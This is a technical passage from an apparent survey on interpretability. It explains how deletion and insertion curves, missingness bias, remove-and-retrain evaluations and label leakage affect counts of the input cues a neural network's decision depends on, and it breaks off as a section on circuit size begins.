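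The rule that certainty requires more cues applies only when both methods allow the same changes. The anchors software may fill a region with part of another photograph, while a verifier may change each pixel's value by at most 0.01. If no change that small can alter the label, the guaranteed subset is empty, but an anchor for the same image may need several regions. A greedy search can also return an anchor that is longer than necessary.

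Widening the range has much the same effect as demanding more certainty. Every counterexample in a narrow range also lies in a wider one, so the minimum subset size can only stay the same or rise. Bassan and colleagues measured this effect on MNIST, keeping all other settings the same.

| ε | Average subset size (pixels) | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.007 | 59 | 53 s |
| 0.008 | 88 | 63 s |
| 0.009 | 119 | 82 s |
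| 0.010 | 153 | 95 s |
| 0.011 | 187 | 102 s |
| 0.012 | 219 | 110 s |

Boumazouza and colleagues describe size as inversely related to ε because wider ranges make the bounds looser, but that reason implies that size rises with ε.

Increasing ε by only 0.005 nearly quadrupled the count, so a verified size means little without the ε used. At ε = 0.01, the proof shows only that changes of up to 0.01 in pixels outside the subset, alone or together, cannot alter the label. A pixel outside the subset may still matter a great deal, because turning it from black to white is a change a hundred times larger.

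## Ablation curves

An ablation curve shows the network's output at every number of cues, from all of them down to none, whereas a search for a sufficient subset returns one count for one requirement. Once the cues are ranked, drawing the curve for n cues takes only about n runs of the network.

### Deletion and insertion

1. Rank the cues from most to least important, usually by attribution score.
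2. Starting from the full input, remove the cues one at a time, highest-ranked first, and record the output after each removal. This gives the deletion curve.
3. Starting with every cue removed, restore them one at a time in the same order and record the output again. This gives the insertion curve.

In the earlier example, the output is the sum of the contributions 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1, and a removed cue contributes 0.

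| Cues removed or restored | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Insertion | 0 | 8 | 12 | 14 | 15 | 16 |

The deletion and insertion curves often use different replacements for missing inputs. For images, researchers commonly delete pixels by setting them to a constant but start the insertion curve from a blurred copy. Hama, Mase and Owen (2022) explain the blur in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* by noting that an oval patch of real pixels on plain grey might make a classifier return "balloon".

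Definitions of deletion also vary. The deletion formula in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) removes the lowest-ranked cues first. This leaves the top-ranked cues in place, so if both curves use the same replacement for missing cues, the deletion curve is the insertion curve read backwards. The deletion area under this formula is always one minus the insertion area. A deletion curve adds information only if the highest-ranked cues are removed first.

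### Area and crossing point

Most studies reduce a curve to its area. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, use the area over the deletion curve, normalised by the number of cues:

A = (1/n) × Σ [f(x) − f(xₖ)], summed over k = 1 to n

Here f(x) is the output on the full input and f(xₖ) is the output without the top k cues. In the example, dividing all outputs by 16 gives drops of 0.5, 0.75, 0.875, 0.9375 and 1, so A is 0.81.

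The crossing point is the number of cues removed or restored when the decision first changes. If the decision requires an output of at least 7, the deletion curve crosses that threshold after two removals and the insertion curve after one restoration. The insertion crossing is the size of a set of cues sufficient for the decision, and the deletion crossing is the size of a set whose removal changes the decision. Each is only an upper limit on the size of the smallest such set, because the curve might cross sooner if the cues were ranked differently.

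The area under an ablation curve is the average output, so very different curves can have the same area. Hama and colleagues describe a photograph of an albatross whose deletion curve has an area of 0.27. They interpret this to mean that about 27% of the pixels must be removed before the classifier completely stops recognizing the bird. That is right only if the output stays at 1 until that point and then drops straight to 0. A steady decline that reaches zero at 54% of the pixels has the same area, and so does an immediate drop to 0.27 with no further change. Irrelevant cues also affect the area. Adding five of them to the example raises A from 0.81 to 0.91 but leaves both crossing points unchanged.

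### The shapes of four simple policies

Suppose an input has ten cues, the output runs from 0 to 1, and the decision holds while the output is at least 0.5.

| Policy | Deletion curve | Insertion curve | Crossing points (deletion, insertion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cue decides | Falls to 0 at the first step | Rises to 1 at the first step | 1, 1 |
| Ten equal cues add up | Straight line down | Straight line up | 6, 5 |
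| Any one of the ten suffices | Stays at 1 until the last step | Rises to 1 at the first step | 10, 1 |
| All ten are needed together | Falls to 0 at the first step | Stays at 0 until the last step | 1, 10 |

A fast drop in the deletion curve can therefore mean either that one cue determines the decision or that the decision requires all ten. The insertion curve distinguishes the two cases.

A slow fall is ambiguous as well, especially when researchers average curves over many inputs. For example, if any one favourable cue is enough for a policy's decision, and ten inputs contain from one to ten such cues respectively, removing one cue at a time from each input reverses one decision per step, and the average output falls in a straight line. Ten equal cues whose effects add up give the same line. But the average insertion curve reaches 1 after one step if the cues are backups for one another,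 and only 0.1 if their effects add up. Slow deletion with fast insertion therefore points to backup cues, while slow curves in both directions point to many small contributions.

*Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) combines the two curves into a single score, which amounts to the insertion area minus the deletion area when both use the same replacement. The three policies in the table that use all ten cues each score 0.1 (0.55 − 0.45, 1 − 0.9 and 0.1 − 0), and the policy with one deciding cue scores 1. If k interchangeable cues out of n determine the output, the score is 1 − (k − 1)/n however they combine. In this special case the score does give a count, but it no longer shows whether the cues are backups. Real cues are seldom interchangeable, and the formula also requires a ranking that puts all k of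 them first.

#### Comparing areas between networks

Edin and colleagues calculated the range of A for four small models. Each model has four cues with a value of 1, and removing a cue sets it to 0. Removing the cues in the order that lowers the output fastest gives the highest A, and removing them in the order that preserves the output longest gives the lowest.

| Model | Lowest A | Highest A |
|---|---|---|
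| 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄ | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄ | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 0.7(x₁ or x₂) + 0.3(x₃ or x₄) | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| 0.7(x₁ and x₂) + 0.3(x₃ and x₄) | 0.65 | 0.925 |

The second and fourth models have almost the same highest value, though one gets most of its output from a single cue and the other needs all four. Their lowest values are far apart.

The limits differ as much between trained language models. On the same short Yelp reviews, the highest possible A was around 0.3 for one network and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 is close to the maximum for the first and poor for the second. Edin and colleagues recommend rescaling each score to (A − lowest)/(highest − lowest). This makes sense for judging how good a ranking is, but an investigator who wants to count cues should keep the limits, because they depend partly on how many cues each network uses. Edin and colleagues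 suspect that crossing points have a similar bias, since a network that uses fewer cues changes its decision sooner, but an investigator counting cues wants to measure that difference.

### Regression models and interactions

A regression model predicts a quantity such as a price, so it has no label to change and often no natural empty input. Hama and colleagues turn one record into a reference record by replacing one value at a time. Their insertion test starts with the replacements expected to raise the prediction most, and their deletion test starts with those expected to lower it most. The score is the area between the resulting curve of predictions and a straight line joining its two ends.

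If the cues simply add up, the average curve over all random orders is that straight line. An interaction bends it, because the interaction takes effect only after the last of its cues has changed. The expected area above the line is

((n + 1)/2) × Σ Δᵤ × (1 − |u|)/(1 + |u|)

where u runs over groups of cues, |u| is the size of a group, and Δᵤ is the part of the change that appears only when every cue in the group has changed. Take two cues whose removal lowers the output from 1 to 0. If either suffices, the outputs are 1, 1 and 0 in any order, which puts the curve 0.5 above the line at the middle step. If both are needed, the outputs are 1, 0 and 0, and the curve is 0.5 below it. Random orders can therefore reveal backup cues without any ranking at all. A straight average curve doesn't prove that the cues add up, however, since interactions of opposite sign can cancel.

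Interactions also explain why a good attribution score may not give the best order. Hama and colleagues construct a case with three cues that raise the output by 3, 2 and 1 when changed alone, where the first two overlap. If the overlap is 1.5, the Shapley values are 2.25, 1.25 and 1. Changing the cues in that order gives outputs of 3, 3.5 and 4.5. Changing the third cue before the second gives 3, 4 and 4.5, which is a larger area under the curve, because the second cue mostly repeats the first. The Shapley order is always the best for logistic regression and any other increasing function of a sum.

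In tests on 391 house prices from Bangalore, KernelSHAP had an average insertion score of 0.63 and integrated gradients had 0.57. The plain gradient scored −0.09, slightly worse than the −0.02 for a random order.

The choice of reference record mattered too. For a network that predicts a physical mass from 16 measurements of electron collisions, the insertion and deletion scores under KernelSHAP had a correlation of 0.82 when the reference was a nearby record with a very different prediction, but −0.28 when records were paired at random. Hama and colleagues point out that the two tests can even give different results on whether an image classification depends on few pixels or many. Insertion into a blurred background may require many, while deletion towards an adversarial image (one altered slightly to change the label) may require few, and both results are correct because the references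 differ.

### How far the count depends on the ranking

Møller and colleagues developed Ra-NEM, which trains a second network to rank pixels specifically for these curves. During training, the method keeps a random number of top-ranked pixels and adjusts the ranking so that the classifier still gives its original label a high probability. They compared Ra-NEM with integrated gradients and with RISE, which scores a pixel by the classifier's average output over random masks that leave that pixel visible. The table shows the average share of the image that had been replaced with zeros when the label changed.

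| Ranking | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 16.8% | 21.2% |
| RISE | 24.2% | 43.8% |
| Integrated gradients | 31.3% | 53.2% |

An investigator who used only integrated gradients would conclude that changing ConvNeXt's label requires ablating half the image, when a fifth is enough. Each figure is an upper limit, so the lowest is the most informative, and a better ranking could lower it further. No method was best in every test. On VGG16, an older network, RISE came first by the difference between insertion and deletion areas, and Ra-NEM came fifth.

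Sometimes no single ranking of the cues is best at every count. In the earlier film review, "superb" alone gives a score of 0.9, while "very" and "good" together give 0.95. The best single word, "superb", isn't in the best pair, so any ranking falls short at either one word or two. Møller and colleagues call the missing property monotonicity, and concede that it is unrealistic for many models.

#### Language models

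In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) drew both curves for two open language models, removing or restoring 5% of the tokens at a time. They recorded how often the answer differed from the original, so a good ranking has a high area under the deletion curve and a low area under the insertion curve. These are some of their results for Llama-3.1-8B on film reviews (IMDb) and on yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ). Value Zeroing blanks out one token's internal representation at a time and measures the effect, and DeepLIFT is a faster method related to integrated gradients.

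| Ranking | IMDb deletion | IMDb insertion | BoolQ deletion | BoolQ insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 0.262 | 0.083 | 0.249 | 0.190 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.196 | 0.124 | 0.296 | 0.099 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.169 | 0.128 | 0.285 | 0.114 |
| Random order | 0.177 | 0.172 | 0.229 | 0.209 |

Value Zeroing did best on the reviews, and DeepLIFT did best on the questions. Integrated gradients was slightly worse than a random order at reversing the prediction for a review, but clearly better at restoring it.

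If each answer changes only once along the curve, we can convert areas based on changed answers into crossing points. Under that assumption, with Value Zeroing, about 8% of the tokens were enough to restore the original verdict on a review, but about 74% had to be removed to reverse it. Backup cues would produce this pattern, and long reviews do tend to repeat their opinion. Default answers could also produce it, because the model returns some verdict even on an empty review, and a decision that matches this default may never change as tokens are removed.

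The unit removed can also be an attribute. *TabSHAP* (2026) writes each record of a table into a language model's prompt as name-value pairs, then deletes whole pairs while leaving the instructions intact. Its curves therefore count attributes, regardless of how many tokens each one takes up.

### When the ranking and the evaluation share a removal method

Covert and colleagues showed in 2020 that a ranking can score well simply because the evaluation removes cues in the same way the ranking method did. They computed Shapley values for 100 handwritten digits from MNIST, once by replacing absent pixels with zeros and once with a surrogate, a second network trained to approximate the output when pixels are missing. They then drew insertion and deletion curves with each kind of removal. The curves plot the network's loss, a measure of error, so a smaller area under the curve is better for insertion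 and a larger area is better for deletion.

| Removal in the evaluation | Removal in the ranking | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | Zeros | 0.134 | 10.286 |
| Zeros | Surrogate | 0.347 | 4.443 |
| Surrogate | Zeros | 0.100 | 0.466 |
| Surrogate | Surrogate | 0.014 | 3.151 |

On both tests, the ranking that matched the evaluation scored best. The blank area at the top of a handwritten 4, which distinguishes it from a 9, shows why. Its pixels are already zero, so a ranking based on zeros assigns them no importance, and an evaluation based on zeros cannot reveal the omission.

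Later comparisons on image classifiers gave mixed results on whether the choice of replacement changes how attribution methods rank. Blücher and colleagues ranked three methods by how fast the output fell when the most important regions were removed first. Integrated gradients ranked first when the replacements were parts of other photographs and last when an image generator produced them. Removing the least important regions first reversed these two positions. Møller and colleagues, testing ConvNeXt, found the same order of methods with noise, zeros and blurring, although Ra-NEM's insertion area minus its deletion area ranged from 0.26 with blurring to 0.47 with zeros.

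Hameed, Au-Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *BASED-XAI*, therefore vary the ranking's baseline and the evaluation's replacement separately, and add three checks for tabular data:

- a curve for cues removed in random order
- a horizontal line at the performance of a model trained on shuffled labels
- a vertical line at the rank of the most highly placed of four random, meaningless cues added to the data

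A curve that drops below the horizontal line probably reflects unfamiliar inputs as well as lost information. On synthetic data, replacing each value with the most distant one available pushed performance below this line within the first 15% of cues, so the early fall is weak evidence of how many cues the model used. The vertical line gives a rough count of the cues whose influence the ranking can distinguish from noise. This count also depends on what is treated as one cue. A census dataset in the study has eight categorical attributes, which the network receives as 100 columns, one for each category. Hameed and colleagues add up the scores of each attribute's columns before ranking the attribute.

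## How removing inputs distorts the count

Removing a cue takes information away from the network, but it also creates an input unlike those in the training data. The output can change for either reason, but only the effect of the lost information is relevant to counting the cues a decision depends on.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large the second effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, to 76.68% accuracy on ImageNet. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so the remaining 10% of the pixels held most of the information the task requires. The original network failed mainly because the images were unfamiliar, so the drop in its accuracy is weak evidence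 of how many pixels it uses on ordinary photographs.

### Missingness bias

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out square patches of ImageNet photographs and recorded ResNet-50's labels. With half of each image blacked out, the labels shifted towards a few classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. ResNet-50 labelled one masked photograph of a flatworm a crossword puzzle, which the black squares resemble. Jain and colleagues call this systematic distortion missingness bias. The labels changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were removed first, and once a quarter of the image was black, most of the new labels were unrelated to the original ones.

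For a network like ResNet-50, a deletion curve mainly reflects how many patches of the image have been blacked out. Jain and colleagues removed patches in four orders. Three followed LIME scores, computed for the network itself, for a copy trained from a different random start, and for a different architecture. The fourth was random. All four orders changed ResNet-50's labels at roughly the same rate.

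The bias can raise or lower a count, depending on the decision. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe a classifier that correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan but switches to "healthy" when they mask irrelevant parts of the scan and leave the tumour visible. A search for a sufficient subset would have to keep some of those irrelevant parts to preserve the tumour verdict, so its count would be too high. For a scan labelled healthy, the masking itself favours the verdict, so the count would be too low. A count of the removals needed to change the decision would instead be too low for the tumour scan and too high for the healthy one. These effects on the count are inferred from the bias, and neither paper states them.

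#### Measuring the bias

The usual measure compares how often the network predicts each class on masked and on clean inputs:

Missingness bias = Σ q(c) ln [q(c) / p(c)], summed over the classes c

Here p(c) is the share of clean inputs that the network assigns to class c, and q(c) is the same share for masked inputs. The sum is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, and is zero when they match. If a network classifies half of the clean scans as healthy but 90% of the masked ones, the bias is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, or about 0.37.

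The measure can miss errors because it uses only the total share of each verdict. If the verdicts were split evenly between healthy and tumour, and masking swapped every one, the shares would stay the same and the bias would be zero. The bias can also be positive when the network responds sensibly. Suppose 60% of scans are healthy and an investigator masks the whole image. With no information, the network's best guess is "healthy" every time, which gives a bias of ln(1/0.6), or 0.51.

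#### Correcting the outputs

Sridhar and colleagues' method, MCal, leaves the network unchanged and corrects its class scores. If z is the list of raw scores for a masked input, the corrected list is Wz + b, where W is a matrix and b is a list of constants. They fit W and b so that the corrected label on the masked input matches the network's label on the clean one. With two classes, W and b contain six numbers in total. The fitting problem is convex, so the fit can't get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. Because the bias grows with the share of cues removed, they recommend fitting a separate correction for each share.

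Tests of MCal on medical images, exam questions and tables compared it with alternatives that included retraining on masked inputs. On one of the tabular datasets, the bias was 0.102 for the uncorrected model and 0.00002 after correction with MCal. Using the model's built-in handling of missing values instead raised the bias to 0.213. MCal often, but not always, did better than retraining. Retraining reduced the bias to 0.0007 on brain scans but left biases of 0.15 and 0.17 on the two sets of exam questions.

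The correction did not harm accuracy on clean inputs, and Sridhar and colleagues conclude that missingness bias is often a superficial feature of the outputs. They do not discuss a problem that the fitting target creates for counting, which is that it rewards agreement with the clean label even when the mask has hidden all the evidence for that label. A corrected model may therefore keep its decision partly because the correction was fitted to preserve decisions, which would make sufficient subsets look smaller than they are. MCal also requires the raw class scores, which some commercial language models don't provide. It can overfit when there are many classes, because with 1,000 classes it has about a million numbers to fit.

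#### Identical decisions with different counts

*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) shows that models can make the same decisions on ordinary inputs but behave very differently on masked ones. The researchers added a detector to a model that rates film reviews. The detector recognises whether a text is a complete review, only the 10% of its words with the highest attribution scores, or the review without those words. Complete reviews go to the original model. For the other two kinds of text, the combined system sets the confidence directly.

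| Text given to the model | Original model's confidence in its verdict | With the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Only the top 10% of words | 85.8% | 100% |
| Everything except those words | 77.7% | 1.6% |

Both versions give the same verdicts on the complete test reviews. Removing a tenth of the words usually leaves the first version's verdict unchanged but almost always reverses the second's. Even when the removed words were chosen at random, confidence fell by an average of 0.01 in the first version and 0.65 in the second.

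The experiment shows that two networks that make the same decisions in use can have opposite counts. It does not show how large the error usually is, because nobody trains ordinary networks this way.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed a way around unfamiliar inputs called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image by the original network's attribution scores.
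2. Replace the top-ranked share of pixels, such as 10% or 50%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat for other shares, training several networks each time to average out chance.

The new network was trained on images containing the replacement colour, so the colour is no longer unfamiliar input. Across three large image collections, the gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a variant of the gradient method) did no better than a random ranking at finding pixels whose removal lowered accuracy. Two methods that combine scores from many noisy copies of an image did much better.

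Both Hooker and colleagues and Hsia and colleagues point out that ROAR no longer tests the network whose decisions the investigator wanted to explain. Suppose the earlier lender's model decides by income, which always rises and falls with rent. If the investigator removes income and retrains, the new model learns to use rent and is just as accurate. ROAR then doesn't show that the original model depended entirely on income. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant input is gone, and recommend looking for a sudden drop after removing more inputs.

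A retrained model may also use cues that the original ignored. If a penalty on the weights made the original model drop rent and use only income, a retrained model might use rent. Hooker and colleagues therefore recommend masking the ignored inputs before retraining models that select their inputs explicitly.

#### A test with sixteen inputs

To validate ROAR, Hooker and colleagues generated data with 16 inputs and fitted a linear model by least squares. The label depends on whether a random number z is positive. Input i equals aᵢz/10 + dᵢη + noise, where η is a large disturbance shared by all the inputs, and aᵢ is nonzero for only four inputs. They then removed inputs in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 that carry no information about z. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it did not fall until all 12 were gone. They took this as evidence that the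 early fall was an error and that retraining corrects it.

The formula supports the conclusion that the original model depends on all 16 inputs, although the paper does not draw it. The signal z/10 is small compared with the disturbance η, so the model has to cancel η. The other 12 inputs also contain η, and least squares gives them weight to help cancel it. Removing them leaves η in the output, which is a real effect of removing inputs the model uses. A retrained model can cancel η using the four informative inputs alone. Four inputs are therefore enough for the task, and this is the number ROAR measures.

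Hooker and colleagues infer from the 63.53% accuracy on ImageNet that a small subset of pixels is sufficient for "the actual decision making". Those pixels were sufficient for the new networks, but the original network was right only 0.5% of the time on images reduced in this way.

#### The arrangement of the missing pixels

ROAR's results also depend on how the removed pixels are arranged. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compares two rankings that use no information about the network. One removes pixels scattered at random, and the other removes a single random rectangle. The table shows accuracy after retraining on CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs.

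| Share of pixels removed | Scattered pixels | One rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76% | 66% |
| 50% | 71% | 28% |
| 90% | 62% | 5% |

Removing scattered pixels leaves nearby pixels that hold almost the same information, while removing a rectangle can hide a whole object, such as a bird. Without retraining, however, scattered removal can change the classification more than orderly removal does, because the scattered pattern adds misleading information, as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains. The number of removed pixels is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how they were arranged and whether the network was retrained.

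Song and colleagues blurred the attribution maps of several methods, which makes the removed areas more compact. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the network. Yet Gaussian blurring lowered the retrained network's accuracy, and so improved the ROAR score, in 76 of 81 comparisons.

For example, suppose an input consists of two random bits and the label equals the first. An attribution method marks the first bit as important for some networks and the second for others, and the investigator removes the marked bit. A processing step that ignores the networks and always marks the first bit would get the best possible score, because the remaining bit is unrelated to the label. But its marks would contain no information about which bit any network used.

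### When the mask reveals the class

Retraining creates another error, because a new network can learn from the gaps themselves. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good attribution method marks the object's pixels, and the investigator paints them grey. The position of the grey area still gives the answer, so a retrained network can be right every time, and the method would look useless even though it found the right pixels.

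Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, who give this example, separate the two sources of information with an identity. Let C be the class, M the mask and x′ the image after the gaps have been filled. I(A; B) is the mutual information between A and B, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Then

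I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side limits how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the class information in the remaining pixel values once the mask is known, which is what the evaluation should measure. The second is the class information in the mask. The third is the class information the mask still adds once the filled image is known, and it offsets the second.

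If the two sides are equally likely and the background is plain, the mask contains one bit of class information. Grey paint makes the mask visible in the image, so the third term is zero and the total is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If the filling matched the background perfectly, nobody could recover the mask from the image. The third term would then be one bit and the total would be 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, which is correct because the image no longer contains the object.

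To test how much real masks reveal, Rong and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 masks alone, with no pixel values. With masks from one version of integrated gradients, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images. A second small network identified almost perfectly which pixels had been replaced by a fixed colour, so the third term does little to offset the class information leaked by the masks.

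*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that retrained accuracy on CIFAR-10 did not fall until 70% of the pixels had been removed, when the pixels were ranked by integrated gradients or guided backpropagation, the two basic methods whose masks Rong and colleagues studied. The rankings may have been poor, but the masks may also have revealed the class and so kept accuracy high. Neither paper connects the two results.

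#### Subsets that predict better than the whole input

A mask can also reveal the class through which values it keeps. Under the definition of label leakage in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024), a selection method leaks if knowing that it selected certain values changes the probability of the label beyond what those values themselves imply.

Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, prove that when a method computes its scores for the true label, the selected cues can predict that label better than the full input. The method gives low scores to evidence against the label, so the top cues exclude it. In their illustration, a patient's discharge notes imply a 55% chance of readmission. Removing "denies" from "denies chest pain" could raise the apparent chance to 80%.

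They tested this on heart recordings, retinal photographs and discharge notes, using a separate model trained on randomly masked inputs. On all three datasets, many of the seven common methods tested, including SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients, selected subsets that predicted the true label better than the full input did. Part of this improvement could be error in the separate model, which may handle short inputs better than long ones. They also tested two methods that provably cannot leak the label on average. The subsets these methods selected predicted the label only slightly better than the full input in a few cases, so leakage probably accounts for most of the improvement seen with the common methods.

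Scoring the predicted class instead of the true one removes the average advantage, because the prediction contains no information beyond what is in the input. Jethani and colleagues prove that the selected cues can still make the predicted class look too likely on some inputs, which lowers the count of sufficient cues.

### Leakage and the 5% images

These objections bear on the finding that new networks trained on 5% of each CIFAR-10 image matched full-image accuracy. Carter and colleagues chose the pixels using the original network's predicted class, to avoid adding information about the true class when the prediction was wrong. But the prediction is right for 92% to 95% of test images, so a new network could reach about that accuracy even if the selected pixels revealed only the prediction.

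In the control, new networks did much worse on random pixels, so the choice of pixels matters. The control doesn't show whether the selected pixels helped because their values were more useful or because the mask carried information about the class, since random selection removes both advantages.

Carter and colleagues also trained networks on pixels selected using a different architecture. Accuracy stayed high for all six pairs of architectures, and the researchers concluded that the pixels are valid signals that do not depend on the model. The table also gives the networks' accuracy on full images for comparison.

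| Source of the images | New ResNet20 | New ResNet18 | New VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chosen by a ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| 5% chosen by a ResNet18 | 94.9% | 95.0% | 94.9% |
| 5% chosen by a VGG16 | 92.1% | 92.6% | 92.6% |
| Full images | 92.5% | 95.2% | 93.7% |

Accuracy on the reduced images depends almost entirely on which network chose the pixels. ResNet20 is more accurate when it sees only the 5% of pixels chosen by ResNet18, a more accurate network, than when it sees the whole image. A natural explanation is that the selected pixels encode ResNet18's prediction. This is an inference from the published figures, and neither Carter and colleagues nor the papers on leakage make it. The pixels could encode the prediction through their positions, their values or both. Training a network on the positions alone, as Rong and colleagues did for other masks, would help distinguish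 these possibilities.

Tests on full images only partly support this explanation. The ResNet20s trained on selected pixels classified 21% of full images correctly, while those trained on random pixels classified 39% correctly, as if the first group had learned something that full images don't contain. The difference was smaller for ResNet18, and the VGG16s trained on selected pixels did better than those trained on random pixels. Full images are unfamiliar to all these networks, so this test has the same weakness as masking.

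Leakage through retraining does not affect the original counts of sufficient pixels. The original networks reached the confidence threshold on those pixels without ever having trained on masked images, so they could not have learned to use information encoded in the masks. The counts hold for those networks when the other pixels are set to their average. The claim that 5% of the pixels contain enough information for the task is less well supported.

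### What the remedies do to the count

Most remedies make a network's output more stable when cues are missing. This tends to raise the number of cues that must be removed to change a decision and lower the number needed to keep it. The table separates measured effects from expected ones.

| Remedy | Removals needed to change the decision | Cues needed to keep the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Filling gaps from neighbouring pixels | Rises (expected) | Falls (expected) |
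| Dropping patches from a transformer's input | Rises (Jain and colleagues) | Falls (expected) |
| Training with half the patches missing | Rises (Jain and colleagues) | Unclear |
| Training and testing with a fifth of the pixels missing | Unclear | Rises (Carter and colleagues) |
| Correcting the outputs with MCal | Rises (expected) | Falls (expected) |

The expectations for MCal are based on tests with brain scans. After correction, keeping only the top-ranked cues preserved the model's confidence better, and removing those cues changed its confidence less.

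#### Realistic replacement values

Rong and colleagues fill each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, giving the four direct neighbours a weight of 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones 1/12 each. When some neighbours are also missing, the program solves for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise so that a network cannot easily recognise the filled pixels. Their evaluation method, ROAD ("remove and debias"), uses this filling without retraining the network.

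Eight attribution methods were ranked twice, by removing the most important pixels first and by removing the least important first. With a fixed colour in place of the removed pixels and no retraining, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.01. ROAD's filling method raised it to 0.58. When the most important pixels were removed first, it also raised the correlation between rankings with and without retraining from 0.15 to 0.84. ROAD took 33 seconds per attribution method, compared with 65 minutes for ROAR. These correlations measure agreement about which attribution method is best, so they do not show that a pixel count is correct. Song and colleagues found that blurring the attribution maps improved ROAD scores in 78 of 81 comparisons, so ROAD still favours compact masks.

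Realistic filling can lead to an undercount of the cues the function uses. Neighbouring pixels in CIFAR-10 have a correlation of 0.89, so the filled value is often close to the original, and an important pixel may seem not to matter.

A vision transformer can avoid replacement values because it processes an image as a list of patches and can run on a shorter list. As Jain and colleagues dropped more patches from the images given to a small vision transformer, its predicted labels stayed the same much longer than ResNet-50's did with black patches, and its predictions did not drift towards a few classes. The two networks also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the removal method.

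#### Training with missing inputs

Jain and colleagues also retrained ResNet-50 with a random half of the patches blacked out. More patches could then be removed before its label changed, and its own LIME scores identified influential patches better than the three other orders did. In Carter and colleagues' study, training with missing pixels enlarged the sufficient subsets. The two results need not conflict, because Carter and colleagues required 99% confidence, while Jain and colleagues recorded only whether the label changed. A network can keep its label under heavier masking and still need more pixels to reach 99% confidence.

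Any such training changes the policy, so the new count applies only to the retrained network. In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) try to limit the change by briefly fine-tuning the existing network on randomly masked inputs. These masks don't depend on any attribution method, so the network cannot learn from them to read information encoded in one method's masks. During evaluation, the program removes random cues from among the s highest-ranked, but never more than the share of the input masked in training. If that share is 10% of 1,024 pixels, the program removes at most 102, even if the test calls for removing half of the top 400, which would be 200.

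To test the procedure, Zheng and colleagues added increasing amounts of random error to a good attribution method, which gave them a set of methods whose order from best to worst they knew. F-Fidelity recovered this order better than earlier measures on images, time series and text. They also show that if the attribution method is faithful, the score plotted against s forms steps, and the number of influential cues can be worked out from the step lengths. This comes close to a direct count, but it depends on having a good ranking of the inputs. The limit on removal could also hide backup cues. For example, if any one of 200 pixels is enough for the decision, removing 102 of them never changes it.

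Training on random masks doesn't prevent every kind of leakage either. Hsia and colleagues examined an evaluation model trained on randomly masked texts and designed to catch selections that merely encode the label. Two simple encoding schemes still got the best possible scores from it.

#### Reporting several forms of removal

Using several replacements shows how much the count depends on the choice of replacement, without biasing the count up or down. Jain and colleagues computed LIME scores for ResNet-50 with eight different fill colours. The top-ranked patches overlapped between colours hardly more than random selections would.

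For tabular data, Hameed and colleagues compare three replacement values: the median, a random draw from the data and the most distant available value. They replace a categorical attribute as a whole with another valid category, because changing its category columns separately can produce a person with two marital statuses or none. This gave smoother ablation curves, but the new category may still be impossible given the person's other attributes.

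## Circuit size

The counts so far all come from changing a network's inputs and recording its output, but researchers can also intervene inside the network. A circuit is a subset of a network's internal components and connections that reproduces a behaviour when researchers ablate the rest, replacing the output of every other part with a value that carries no information about the current input. Ablation leaves the input intact, though later layers may still receive combinations of values that did not occur in training. Many researchers take a small circuit as a sign that a network does something simple, but the size of a circuit does not necessarily match the number of cues the network uses.

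### How to find and test a circuit

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. For each token, a transformer holds a list of numbers called the residual stream. Attention heads copy information from one token's stream to another's, and small networks called MLPs process each token separately. Every head and MLP adds its output to the stream, where later heads and MLPs can use it. GPT-2 Small, an old language model that researchers still use in this work, has 144 heads, 12 MLPs and 32,491 connections.

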